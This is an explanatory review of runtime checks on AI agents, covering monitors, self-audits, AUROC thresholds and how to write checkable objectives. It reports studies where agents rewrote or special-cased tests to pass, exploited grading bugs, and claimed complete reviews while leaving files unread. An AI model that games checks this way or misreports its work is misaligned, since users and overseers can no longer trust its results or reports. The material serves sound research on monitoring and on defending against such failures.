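# How AI agents check their own progress against an explicit objective while they work

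## What a runtime check is and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps, calling software tools and reading the results. Whoever sets the task can give the agent an explicit objective, which states what must be true when the work ends and what constraints apply along the way. A runtime check is any test, made while the agent works, of whether it is on course to meet that objective or has already met it. People build these checks because nobody guides the agent through each step and its own account of its work can be wrong.

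*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service. An agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and sent a $686 refund to the card, but the airline's database has no record of the refund. The case looks closed, and nobody learns of the error until the money fails to arrive.

### The loop, the run and the ground truth

The mistake is possible because of how agents are built. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), divides an agent into a language model and the ordinary code around it, called the harness. The model only produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up a reservation or issues a refund. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating this until the model stops.

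*ReAct* (2022), an early statement of this loop, separates actions, which reach the outside environment and return an observation, from thoughts, which don't change it. A message to a customer is closer to a thought, even when the agent sends it with a tool. In the simulated refund desk of *trajectory-judge* (2026), one of the agent's seven tools sends a reply, but the simulation ignores the reply's text: "prose has no effect on the world, only on the customer". Nothing in the loop forces the message to agree with the tool results, so an agent can look up the booking, read the fare rules, skip the refund call (or make it and get an error), and still write a fluent closing message.

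A run is one attempt at a task, with the full record of its steps. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) represents a run as a sequence (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ), where each *a* is something the agent does and each *o* is something it sees. In the airline case, o₀ is the customer's request, and no *a* is a successful refund.

Establishing that a run failed requires a ground truth, which is a measurement that does not depend on the agent's own account. In *τ-bench*, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) take it from the final state of the database. For each task, they record in advance the changes a correct agent would make, and they word the simulated customer's instructions so that only one outcome is right. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only one of the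 two, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to be told both sums. The run succeeds if the only change to the database is the return of that bottle, refunded to the right credit card, and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent may otherwise conduct the conversation as it likes.

Yao and colleagues themselves point out that this measurement would miss an agent that processed the return without asking the customer to confirm, because the final database would still be correct. The airline rules in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to *τ-bench*, require the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit yes before updating a booking. That rule is a constraint, and so part of the objective, but comparing final states cannot detect a breach of it. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that a single test of the end state also ignores how efficiently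 the agent worked and how well it dealt with the customer.

A refund in the database does not prove that the agent succeeded. The refund tool in *trajectory-judge* accepts any existing order that has not been refunded, as long as the amount is positive and no more than the order total. It does not check whether the customer is eligible. In four of the six *trajectory-judge* scenarios, the agent should pass the case to a human, so a refund would be evidence of failure.

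A runtime check has to estimate whether the agent's work is correct, early enough for the estimate to be useful, and it has no answer key. Benchmark designers know the right final state for each task, but nobody has written one down for a request that a live customer sent a minute ago.

Failed runs are hardest to catch when the agent's report disagrees with the ground truth. Advani uses "false success" for a failed run that the agent presents as completed, and "honest failure" for one in which the agent admits that it cannot do the task or hands the customer to a human. An honest failure may do as much harm, but anyone who reads the last message can see that the run failed.

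### Four kinds of check

Runtime checks differ in who or what does the checking. In a self-audit, the model that does the work also checks it. For example, before the airline agent may close the conversation, the harness instructs it to reread the request and cite the tool result that shows the refund. An observer is a separate model that reads the run and judges it against the objective. The goal commands in coding products use one of these two methods. A written check is code written before deployment, such as a query that looks for a $686 refund on this reservation and holds back the closing message if it finds none. A learned monitor is a statistical model or set of rules fitted to records of past runs. It scores the current run without needing a definition of a refund. Many lookups, no change to the database and then a cheerful closing message might be enough to raise the score.

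In these examples, only the written check queries the database. The other three rely on the record of the run, so their verdicts can be no more accurate than that record. This difference is a design choice. An observer with its own access to the booking system could run the same query, and a written check that only searched the closing message for the word "refunded" would pass the false success.

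### Three questions a check may answer

A runtime check can test whether the agent is making progress, whether it is still pursuing the objective its user set, or whether it has finished. An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the airline agent looks up the same reservation eleven times, it is pursuing the right objective but making no progress. If the customer mentions a seat upgrade in passing and the agent spends the rest of the conversation working efficiently on the upgrade, it is making progress towards a different objective. This movement away from the assigned objective is called goal drift. In the $686 case, the agent may have worked sensibly on the refund until its last step and been wrong only about whether it had finished.

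The questions also differ in when they can be answered. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, a survey of methods for checking software as it runs, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) argue that a monitor needs three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. Their reasoning also applies to agents. The condition "the agent never alters a booking the customer did not mention" becomes permanently false after one forbidden change. Otherwise it stays inconclusive until the run ends, because the next step might break it. "The agent eventually issues the refund" becomes true once the refund goes through, but it can't be false until the run ends, since the refund may still come. "No change to the booking until the customer says yes" can become true or false during the run, depending on whether the customer's yes or the change comes first.

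A check can therefore give a firm verdict on some constraints in the middle of a run, but its verdict on progress at that point is nearly always a forecast. An agent that hasn't completed a refund by step five has not failed, because it may still complete one later.

### Counting the errors

A check's miss rate is the share of failed runs on which it raises no alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs on which it raises one. If a check returns "inconclusive" throughout a failed run, that counts as a miss. Computing either rate requires ground truth about which runs failed.

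Many checks produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score triggers an alarm. The table below uses invented figures for a monitor that has scored 100 failed runs and 100 sound ones. The last two columns give the error rates if the monitor raises an alarm whenever suspicion is at or above the level in that row.

| Suspicion score | Failed runs | Sound runs | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
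|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| High | 60 | 10 | 30% | 10% |
| Medium | 20 | 20 | 10% | 30% |
| Low | 10 | 70 | 0% | 100% |

With the threshold at "high", the monitor catches 70 of the failed runs, misses 30, and raises 10 false alarms. Moving the threshold down a row catches 20 more failures but adds 20 false alarms. The same monitor can therefore have very different miss rates, depending on the threshold.

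Researchers often want a single number that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound run, with ties counting as half. A value of 1.0 means the monitor ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, it ranks pairs incorrectly more often than correctly.

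The table contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one failed and one sound run. Each failed run in the top row outranks all 100 sound runs. Each one in the second row outranks 90 and ties with 10, which counts as 95 because a tie counts as half. Each one in the third row counts as 80, and each one in the fourth as 35. The total is 10 × 100 + 60 × 95 + 20 × 80 + 10 × 35 = 8,650, and dividing it by 10,000 gives an AUROC of 0.865.

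That looks like a good monitor, but it would catch few failures if every alarm froze a customer's conversation and the airline accepted almost no false alarms. The airline would then have to set the threshold at "very high", where the monitor catches 10 of the 100 failures. The AUROC doesn't show this because most of its value comes from lower rows of the table. The 60 failed runs in the second row score higher than nearly all the successful runs, which raises the AUROC, but none of them triggers an alarm at the strict threshold.

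A hypothetical second monitor gives the sound runs the same scores as the first, but places 40, 20, 30 and 10 failed runs at the four score levels, from highest to lowest. Its AUROC is also 0.865, but at the strict threshold it catches 40 failures, four times as many as the first monitor.

For this reason, a study that reports only an AUROC leaves out the figure that matters most to an operator. Advani reports a second measure alongside the AUROC, based on the share of runs that human reviewers have time to read (the flag rate). The monitor flags that share, starting with the most suspicious runs, and Advani calculates the fraction of false successes that are flagged. This is the recall, or one minus the miss rate. The precision is the fraction of flagged runs that are false successes. The same arithmetic can be applied to all failures in the first monitor's table, where a flag rate of 40%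 covers the top two rows and gives a recall of 70% and a precision of 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. That precision holds only for this table's equal numbers of failures and successes, and it would fall steeply if failures were rare.

A check that answers only yes or no has a single pair of error rates, and its AUROC is the average of the shares of positive and negative cases it classifies correctly. If the first monitor only raised an alarm at "high", its AUROC would be (0.70 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.80, even though it would flag the same runs as the original does at that threshold. Some of the AUROC gap between a scoring monitor and a yes-or-no check can therefore come from the answer format alone.

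The choice of comparison group also matters. Advani measures how well false successes can be separated from true successes and, separately, from honest failures. A check that raises its score whenever the agent apologises might separate honest failures from successes fairly well but be useless when an agent fails and reports success.

Finally, the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, but could stop an alarm from firing if its threshold stayed the same. For the same reason, *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on whether language models can assess their own work, considers separately how well a confidence rating distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and how closely it matches the actual chance of being right. A monitor that orders scores well still needs to be calibrated by setting its normal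 range and alarm threshold from records of the deployment it will watch.

### Older work on monitoring

Psychologists studied a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) split human memory into an object level, where learning and recall happen, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down. Control alone yields no information, so a system that regulates itself needs both. Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own memory as imperfect measurements, with good reason, because students told to study each item until they were sure of perfect recall later recalled only 49%. Upreti and colleagues apply the same two levels to AI agents, placing a monitor above the agent's loop and a controller that intervenes when the monitor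 signals a problem.

In software engineering, runtime verification tests whether one actual run of a system satisfies or violates a stated property. Leucker and Schallhart contrast it with model checking, which needs a model of the system and examines every possible execution of that model. Runtime verification can work on a black box, but it only detects violations and does not repair them. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) combined detection and repair in one cycle. They proposed computer systems that would monitor, analyse, plan and execute in pursuit of an administrator's high-level objectives. Components would monitor themselves against their own objectives, and special "sentinel" components might watch others and issue alerts when they failed, similar to today's self-audits and observers. Kephart and Chess added that programmers would first need tools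 for expressing those goals and constraints in a form that a machine could act on.

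## Writing an objective that can be checked

An agent told to "improve performance" can't check whether it has finished, because the smallest speed-up satisfies the words but the agent could also keep looking for more speed indefinitely. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to long-running work with the company's coding agent, gives this phrase as an example of a weak objective. Its stronger version is to bring 95th-percentile checkout latency below 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark while keeping the correctness tests passing. An agent with that objective can run the benchmark and the tests to learn whether it has finished.

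The 95th percentile is the time within which 95 of every 100 checkouts finish. The choice of statistic matters because an average below 120 ms could still leave one customer in fifteen waiting a second, if the other checkouts took about 50 ms.

### The elements of an objective

OpenAI recommends that an objective define six things. The table applies them to the latency example and adds the failure each one helps prevent.

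| Element | In the latency example | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 95th-percentile latency is below 120 ms | Stopping at any improvement, or never stopping |
| Verification surface (the evidence that proves the outcome) | The checkout benchmark | Declaring success on an impression, or on a flattering measurement |
| Constraints | The correctness tests still pass | Gaining speed by breaking checkout |
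| Boundaries | The agent uses only the checkout service, the benchmark's fixtures and related tests | Side effects in code that has nothing to do with the task |
| Iteration policy | After each attempt, the agent records the change, the result and the next experiment | Trying the same failed fix again |
| Blocked stop condition | If the benchmark can't run or no valid path remains, the agent stops and reports what it tried and what it needs | Endless work, or a false claim of success |

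Suppose latency starts at 180 ms and the agent gets it down to 135 ms. The verdict is still "not done", even though the agent has removed three quarters of the excess over the 120 ms target. If latency drops below 120 ms but a correctness test fails, the verdict is again "not done", because the agent may have saved time by skipping a step that checkout needs. If the benchmark can't run, the latency is unknown, and the agent has to report the obstacle. Running out of budget doesn't count as completion either. In that case Codex should stop, summarise its progress and name the next useful step.

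Benchmark results also fluctuate. If the target were below 120 ms, and one run gave 118 ms and the next 124, whether the agent had met it would depend on which run it checked. OpenAI advises users to say in the objective how to handle a flaky benchmark. A rule such as "below 120 ms on three consecutive runs" would be enough.

The boundaries in OpenAI's example let the agent use the fixtures (the benchmark's prepared inputs) and the tests, but don't specify whether it may edit them. An agent that can edit them could reach 120 ms by making the benchmark easier. A careful author would therefore allow changes only to the checkout service.

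Anthropic's documentation for the similar command in its coding agent, Claude Code, recommends including one measurable end state, such as a test result or an empty queue; a stated check, such as "`npm test` exits 0"; and any constraints that matter, such as not changing any other test file. These correspond to the first three rows of the table. A single end state avoids a half-met condition, which a judge could mark as either met or unmet. The stated check matters because the model that judges completion in Claude Code reads the conversation and runs nothing itself. "All tests in test/auth pass" works as a condition because the agent runs those tests and their output appears in the conversation.

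Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition in case the agent gets stuck. Read literally, the condition is then satisfied after 20 turns even if the agent has accomplished nothing, and Claude Code records a satisfied condition as achieved. Anyone who later counts the achieved goals would have to check which half of the condition ended each run.

An objective can also have the wrong scope. "Fix the failing checkout test" may be too narrow if the fault lies in a component that checkout depends on, and "improve the whole system" is so broad that no evidence could show it was met. OpenAI prefers the objective of making the checkout tests pass on the current branch without changing how the public interface behaves. This specifies the end state and leaves the agent free to find the cause.

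Some work, such as a spreadsheet or a report, has no single test. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* recommends a rubric for such work, which is a list of criteria that a separate grader scores one by one. "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" is a more usable criterion than "The data looks good", which leads to inconsistent scores. Users who have no rubric can give the model a good example of the finished work, ask what makes it good, and turn the answer into criteria. Anthropic's sample rubric, for a financial model that values a company, includes both precise and vague criteria. A grader can easily check whether the spreadsheet projects revenue for at least five years, but the rubric also requires growth assumptions to be "explicitly stated and reasonable", and two competent graders could disagree about what is reasonable.

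### What the agent can see of the outcome

An objective can precisely describe an outcome that the agent has no way to observe. How much a runtime check can establish depends on whether the agent sees the outcome, a proxy for it, or neither.

In the latency example the agent reads the outcome directly, so a very simple check is enough. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs that play arcade games or manage the capacity of a simulated online service, then changed the environment so that some of the programs failed. A one-line rule raised an alarm whenever a program's count of successes fell below half its usual level. In two games and the online service, it missed 7% to 9% of the failures and raised false alarms on at most 5% of episodes in the unchanged environment. The setup favours this rule, because Cao and colleagues also defined a failure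 as losing more than half of the original performance. Still, the rule needed only a count that the program could read while it ran.

Often the agent can see only a proxy for the outcome, meaning something that usually accompanies it. For example, when an airline customer wants $686 back on a card, the agent sees the refund tool's confirmation, but the payment could still bounce two days later. The objective should therefore name the proxy, "the refund tool has confirmed $686 to the card on file", which the agent can check exactly, instead of "the customer has the money", which it can't verify.

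In a longer example from OpenAI's guide, Codex tried to reproduce the numerical results of a finance paper on hedging with neural networks. The original random seeds, training data and trained models had not been published, so an exact replay was impossible. Codex trained replacement models and got close to several of the published results. A close match supports the original claim, but an agent told only to "reproduce the paper" could easily report it as a reproduction of the original experiment. OpenAI therefore recommends deciding before the work starts what will count as exact reproduction, partial reconstruction, proxy support and a blocked claim. The agent can then label each claim separately in its final report.

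Sometimes the agent sees neither the outcome nor a good proxy. In another of Cao and colleagues' tasks, a program compiles a daily report from a set of simulated apps, and the day counts as a success only if the whole report is correct. The program has no access to the correct report. It can check that every field is filled in, that it broke no constraint, and that answers which should agree do agree, but these checks don't prove that the report is correct. Such a task should therefore end with a report that is ready for someone else to verify, and the objective should say who that is.

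### Passing the test without doing the task

A test checks only part of what its author wants, so an agent can pass it without cheating and still fall short. In March, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The changes had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. That figure allows for the reviewers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Some objections concerned style, but in other cases the change broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. The agents could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would, so the result shows more about what passing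 tests proves than about what agents can do.

The gap can grow with the size of the job. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel.

Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that exercised each feature separately and held back tests that combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test might need all three in one query. The specification already required the features to work together. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rates on the hidden tests differed. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of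 the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call this whole gap "reward hacking", the usual term for raising a measured score in ways that defeat its purpose. A few agents did write programs that memorised the test inputs, but an agent that tried honestly and failed to make its features work together would show the same gap. In both cases the user gets a passing test report for software that doesn't work, and tests that combine features would reveal the failure.

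Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that this can happen with tests taken from open-source projects, because developers wrote them to validate one particular change. Such a test rejects a sound solution that uses a different approach, which gives an agent told to make the test pass a reason to abandon good work.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) isolated deliberate shortcuts by making coding tasks impossible to pass honestly. They altered the tests of existing tasks to contradict the written specification, for instance by changing one expected answer from 4 to 5. They told the agents to prioritize the specification, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant the agent had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected value and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained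 programming problems with one wrong value.

Newer models differ widely in how often they pass impossible tasks. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran three Claude models on the short problems. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. All of Sonnet's passes were on tasks with a single wrong value, and it passed 43% of those.

These rates apply to agents that have no honest way to pass, a situation that is rare in ordinary work. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, found attempts to exploit the grading in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%, and the highest rate for any of its fourteen models was 5.3%. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found attempts by nearly every model tested, even though the environment was hardened against such attempts. The two findings are compatible because the first is a share of trials and the second is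 a share of models, and because *Coding or Cheating?* deliberately sought out hard tasks.

Even a modest number of such runs can make a measurement unreliable if they fall on the tasks that most affect the result. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run on the same harness. Scoring those attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.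 METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

The wording of the objective can change how often agents cheat. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest of four prompts, which told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests. It cheated 1% of the time under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, strict wording lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%.

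Giving agents a way to end the run helped there. In the standard setup, the harness kept returning failed submissions to the agent, even though the prompt told it to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. An objective that tells the agent to stop when it is blocked therefore also needs a harness that lets it stop.

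An agent's access to the tests also affects how often it cheats. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but lowered honest performance. Making them read-only preserved honest performance and stopped agents from rewriting them, though other shortcuts remained. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised both honest passes, from 80% to 83%, and cheating, from 33% to 38%, averaged across models.

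Ghosh found that adding the constraint "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" reduced Sonnet 5.5's cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 1. The model still solved 28 of 30 ordinary tasks, compared with 29 before. The constraint has to be in place from the start, because in 16 of 55 cheating runs the agent wrote the shortcut into its first version, before running any test. When Ghosh asked the models, after they had finished, to report what they had changed and anything the user should know, the models disclosed the shortcut in all 55 reports. Without that question, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cheating runs.

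## Having the agent audit its own work

Ghosh's models disclosed their shortcuts when asked, so one easy runtime check is to have the harness make the agent compare its work with the objective before the run ends. OpenAI built such a self-audit into Codex's Goals feature. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) noted its release on 30 April and described it as a loop that continues until Codex judges the goal complete or uses up its budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

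### How Codex Goals works

A user types `/goal` followed by the objective. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide to Codex, the objective serves as both the starting prompt and the completion criteria. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), an account of a joint bug-finding project with OpenAI, gives an example of a vague goal. When told to "find bugs in" a named project, Codex kept running and reported bugs with no real-world impact.

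Codex stores the objective with the thread, the conversation between the user and the agent. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) describes a database table with one goal per thread. Each entry holds the objective, its status, an optional token budget, and running totals of the tokens and time used. According to luna-shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)*, Codex stores the objective this way because one that existed only in a prompt would disappear when the app restarted, and one in global storage could leak into unrelated threads.

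The agent works in turns, each of which ends when it stops calling tools and replies. Codex then starts another turn by itself only if the goal is active and within budget, the thread is idle, no message from the user is waiting, and the user doesn't have it in planning mode. If an automatic turn makes no tool call, Codex doesn't start the next one, which prevents the agent from using its budget on messages about what it intends to do.

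Each automatic turn begins with a hidden message to the model. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, 60ke's Chinese-language analysis of the source code, reproduces much of it. The message repeats the objective and the remaining budget, and tells the model not to redefine success as a smaller or easier task. Before declaring the goal achieved, the model must treat completion as unproven, derive concrete requirements from the objective, and check them against the current state of the work. The audit "must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work". OpenAI says the evidence can include files, tests, logs and benchmark output.

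Suppose Codex gets the checkout service's latency down to 118 ms, below the required 120 ms, and then tidies up the code. The benchmark result no longer describes the current code, so in a proper audit the agent reruns the benchmark and the correctness tests instead of relying on the result it remembers. It also checks the list of changed files for anything outside the agreed boundaries.

A goal can have six statuses, and the model controls only some of the changes between them.

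| Status | Meaning | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Codex may continue working | The user, or the model when asked to create a goal |
| Paused | Work waits for the user | The user or the system |
| Blocked | The agent can't get past an obstacle | The model |
| Complete | The audit found the objective met | The model |
| Budget-limited | The goal has used its tokens | The system |
| Usage-limited | The goal has hit a system-wide usage limit | The system |

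In the first implementation, which patleeman describes, "complete" was the only status the model could give to an existing goal. The version that 60ke analysed adds "blocked", but the prompt allows it only after the same obstacle has come up in at least three consecutive turns. This discourages the model from giving up at the first difficulty, but it also delays the model from stopping and admitting it is stuck, and having that kind of option reduced GPT-5's cheating in *ImpossibleBench*.

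The model ends a goal by calling a tool, and in both descriptions it passes only a status, with no field for a benchmark result or test log. OpenAI's rule that evidence must support completion therefore depends on the model following its prompt, whereas ordinary code enforces the token budget. After each tool call, Codex adds the tokens used to a running total. If the total reaches the limit, Codex changes the status and prompts the model to wrap up.

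The budget measures the resources the work used, not its result, so the separate budget-limited status keeps unfinished runs out of any count of completed goals. A Claude Code condition that ends with "or stop after 20 turns" doesn't distinguish between completing the goal and running out of turns.

### Early experiments with self-correction

Researchers were testing whether models could improve their own work well before products such as Codex had agents do it. In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent that had failed a task wrote a short reflection on what went wrong and read it before trying again. In *Self-Refine* (2023), one model drafted an answer, criticised it and revised it. Both papers reported gains. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues then found that models without outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes changed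 right answers to wrong ones. They also pointed out that some earlier gains came from experiments that used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

Outside feedback matters because rereading an argument gives the model nothing new to compare it with. A coding agent has an advantage because it can run a test and get a result it didn't write, but it has to run the test and report the result accurately.

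### Claims of complete work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents describe their own work accurately when nothing prevents them from doing it. They gave twelve models five review tasks: planning a software team's next sprint from its backlog, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The prompts asked the agents to say how they had scoped their review. Each task's files fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

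The eight commercial models ran in their makers' coding tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

The scoring had two stages. First, code found lines that appeared in only one file, and counted a file as touched only if at least one of its unique lines had reached the agent or a subagent (a helper the agent starts). Then another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's final report with the list of touched and untouched files. It sorted the incomplete runs by whether the agent disclosed the gap, didn't mention it, or explicitly claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading.

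Agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The last three columns below are shares of each model's incomplete runs, and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Runs with an unread file | Claimed a complete review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
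| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
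| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. An operator who relied on the agent to admit incomplete work in its final report would miss 80.4% of the cases where work was incomplete.

The models also mislead in different ways. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or made a false claim that someone could check against the record. Grok-4.6 mostly said nothing about the files it had skipped, so a reviewer looking for false statements would find few. A harness that requires a list of unread files would cover both cases, because a reviewer can detect a missing list as easily as a wrong one.

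These measurements are lenient because a file counted as touched if the agent read even one line of it. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read fewer than half of the lines. Only 19.3% of all runs read everything.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files to find out whether the gaps mattered. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew that the review was partial. The tasks may explain some of these differences, since the defects in the mathematical proofs were harder to spot and that task also produced more admissions. The link between reading the relevant lines and finding a defect was much clearer. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% when they hadn't.

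Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding to review thoroughly, after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't carry over to short or easy jobs. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies. Because the agents were working from ordinary requests, the rates show how unreliable a final report can be when the instructions don't include an audit. They don't measure Codex's completion audit.

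Agents asked to describe their scope concealed a lot, while Ghosh's models disclosed everything. One possible reason is that a shortcut is code the agent wrote, which is still in the record when someone asks about it, whereas a skipped file leaves at most a name in a directory listing. To notice the omission, the agent has to compare the list of files with its own tool calls, which is laborious for a language model but easy to do with code.

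### A robot that reports its own success

*From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's belief about its success with the actual outcome in a simulated household. A language model controlled a one-armed wheeled robot through tools for looking around, moving, and grabbing and placing objects. It had to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf and then, if that worked, swap the mug and the cube. The swap is harder because the robot can hold only one object at a time and has to find a temporary place for the other. At the end, the model called a tool to record whether it believed it had succeeded, and the researchers checked its answer against the positions of the objects in the simulator.

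All four models usually managed the first task. On the swap, Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in all 16 runs, DeepSeek V3.1 in 75.5% of 306, Qwen3 Coder in 66.2% of 320, and GPT-4.1 in 44.4% of 81. The other three models each reported success after some of their failures. Claude never failed, so the experiment can't show whether it would have recognised a failure.

DeepSeek reported success in every run. Combined with its success rates on the two tasks, that gives this confusion matrix, a table that sets belief against outcome:

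| DeepSeek V3.1, both tasks | Believed it had succeeded | Believed it had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Actually succeeded | 542 | 0 |
| Actually failed | 75 | 0 |

The self-report has a false-alarm rate of 0% and a miss rate of 100%, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Someone who looked only at its accuracy, 88% (542 of 617 reports), might think the check worked.

Some runs failed because the model mistook an unstarted task for a finished one and refused to begin it. Shaji and colleagues counted a run as failed after ten such refusals.

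Wrong beliefs could also affect later runs. The robot kept a searchable memory of past attempts, labelled by how well it thought they had gone. Qwen's success rate on the swap fell slightly with more memories, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that failed attempts stored as successes caused the drop. They recommend an external fact-checker for the memory.

The results are weak evidence about current systems because all four models date from 2025, and Shaji and colleagues ran DeepSeek and Qwen in compressed versions, which can make a model worse. Still, the overclaiming experiment found a related problem in much newer models.

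### Why the audit can repeat the mistake

An agent that misunderstands the objective will probably misunderstand it again during the audit. Suppose a customer asks for a refund to the original card, and the agent takes this to mean store credit. It issues the credit, rereads the request, sees that the tool call succeeded, and concludes that the work is done, because it is checking the result against its own misreading of the request.

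Repeating the audit doesn't solve this. In an invented example, 60 of 100 failed runs come from misreading the objective and 40 from slips such as a forgotten step. If the agent repeats every misreading when it audits but catches 90% of the slips, the audit detects 36 failures and misses 64. A second audit that catches 90% of the remaining four slips lowers the miss rate only from 64% to about 60%. Further audits can't lower it below 60%, because the agent repeats the same misreadings each time.

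The record can also mislead the auditor. If the agent wrote "all files reviewed" halfway through the run, that sentence is still in its context when the audit begins, and the agent may mistake it for evidence. The same is true of a subagent's summary. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. When the researchers required six Claude and GPT models to use subagents, more runs touched every file. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews still didn't disclose the gap.

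Training may have the same effect. If graders reward reports that sound successful, a model can learn to write them whether or not it did the work, and it will do the same when it audits itself. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they cite OpenAI, which blamed such graders for false claims that o3, an older model, made about its actions. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete runs were still misleading. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to disclose their gaps.

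### What a self-audit does well

A self-audit still has advantages. The agent has seen every tool result, including failed attempts and odd error messages that a short summary would omit. The audit needs only one more turn, while a separate observer has to read the whole run. The agent can also act on a doubt immediately. If it isn't sure that the tests still pass, it can run them, which Claude Code's completion judge can't do.

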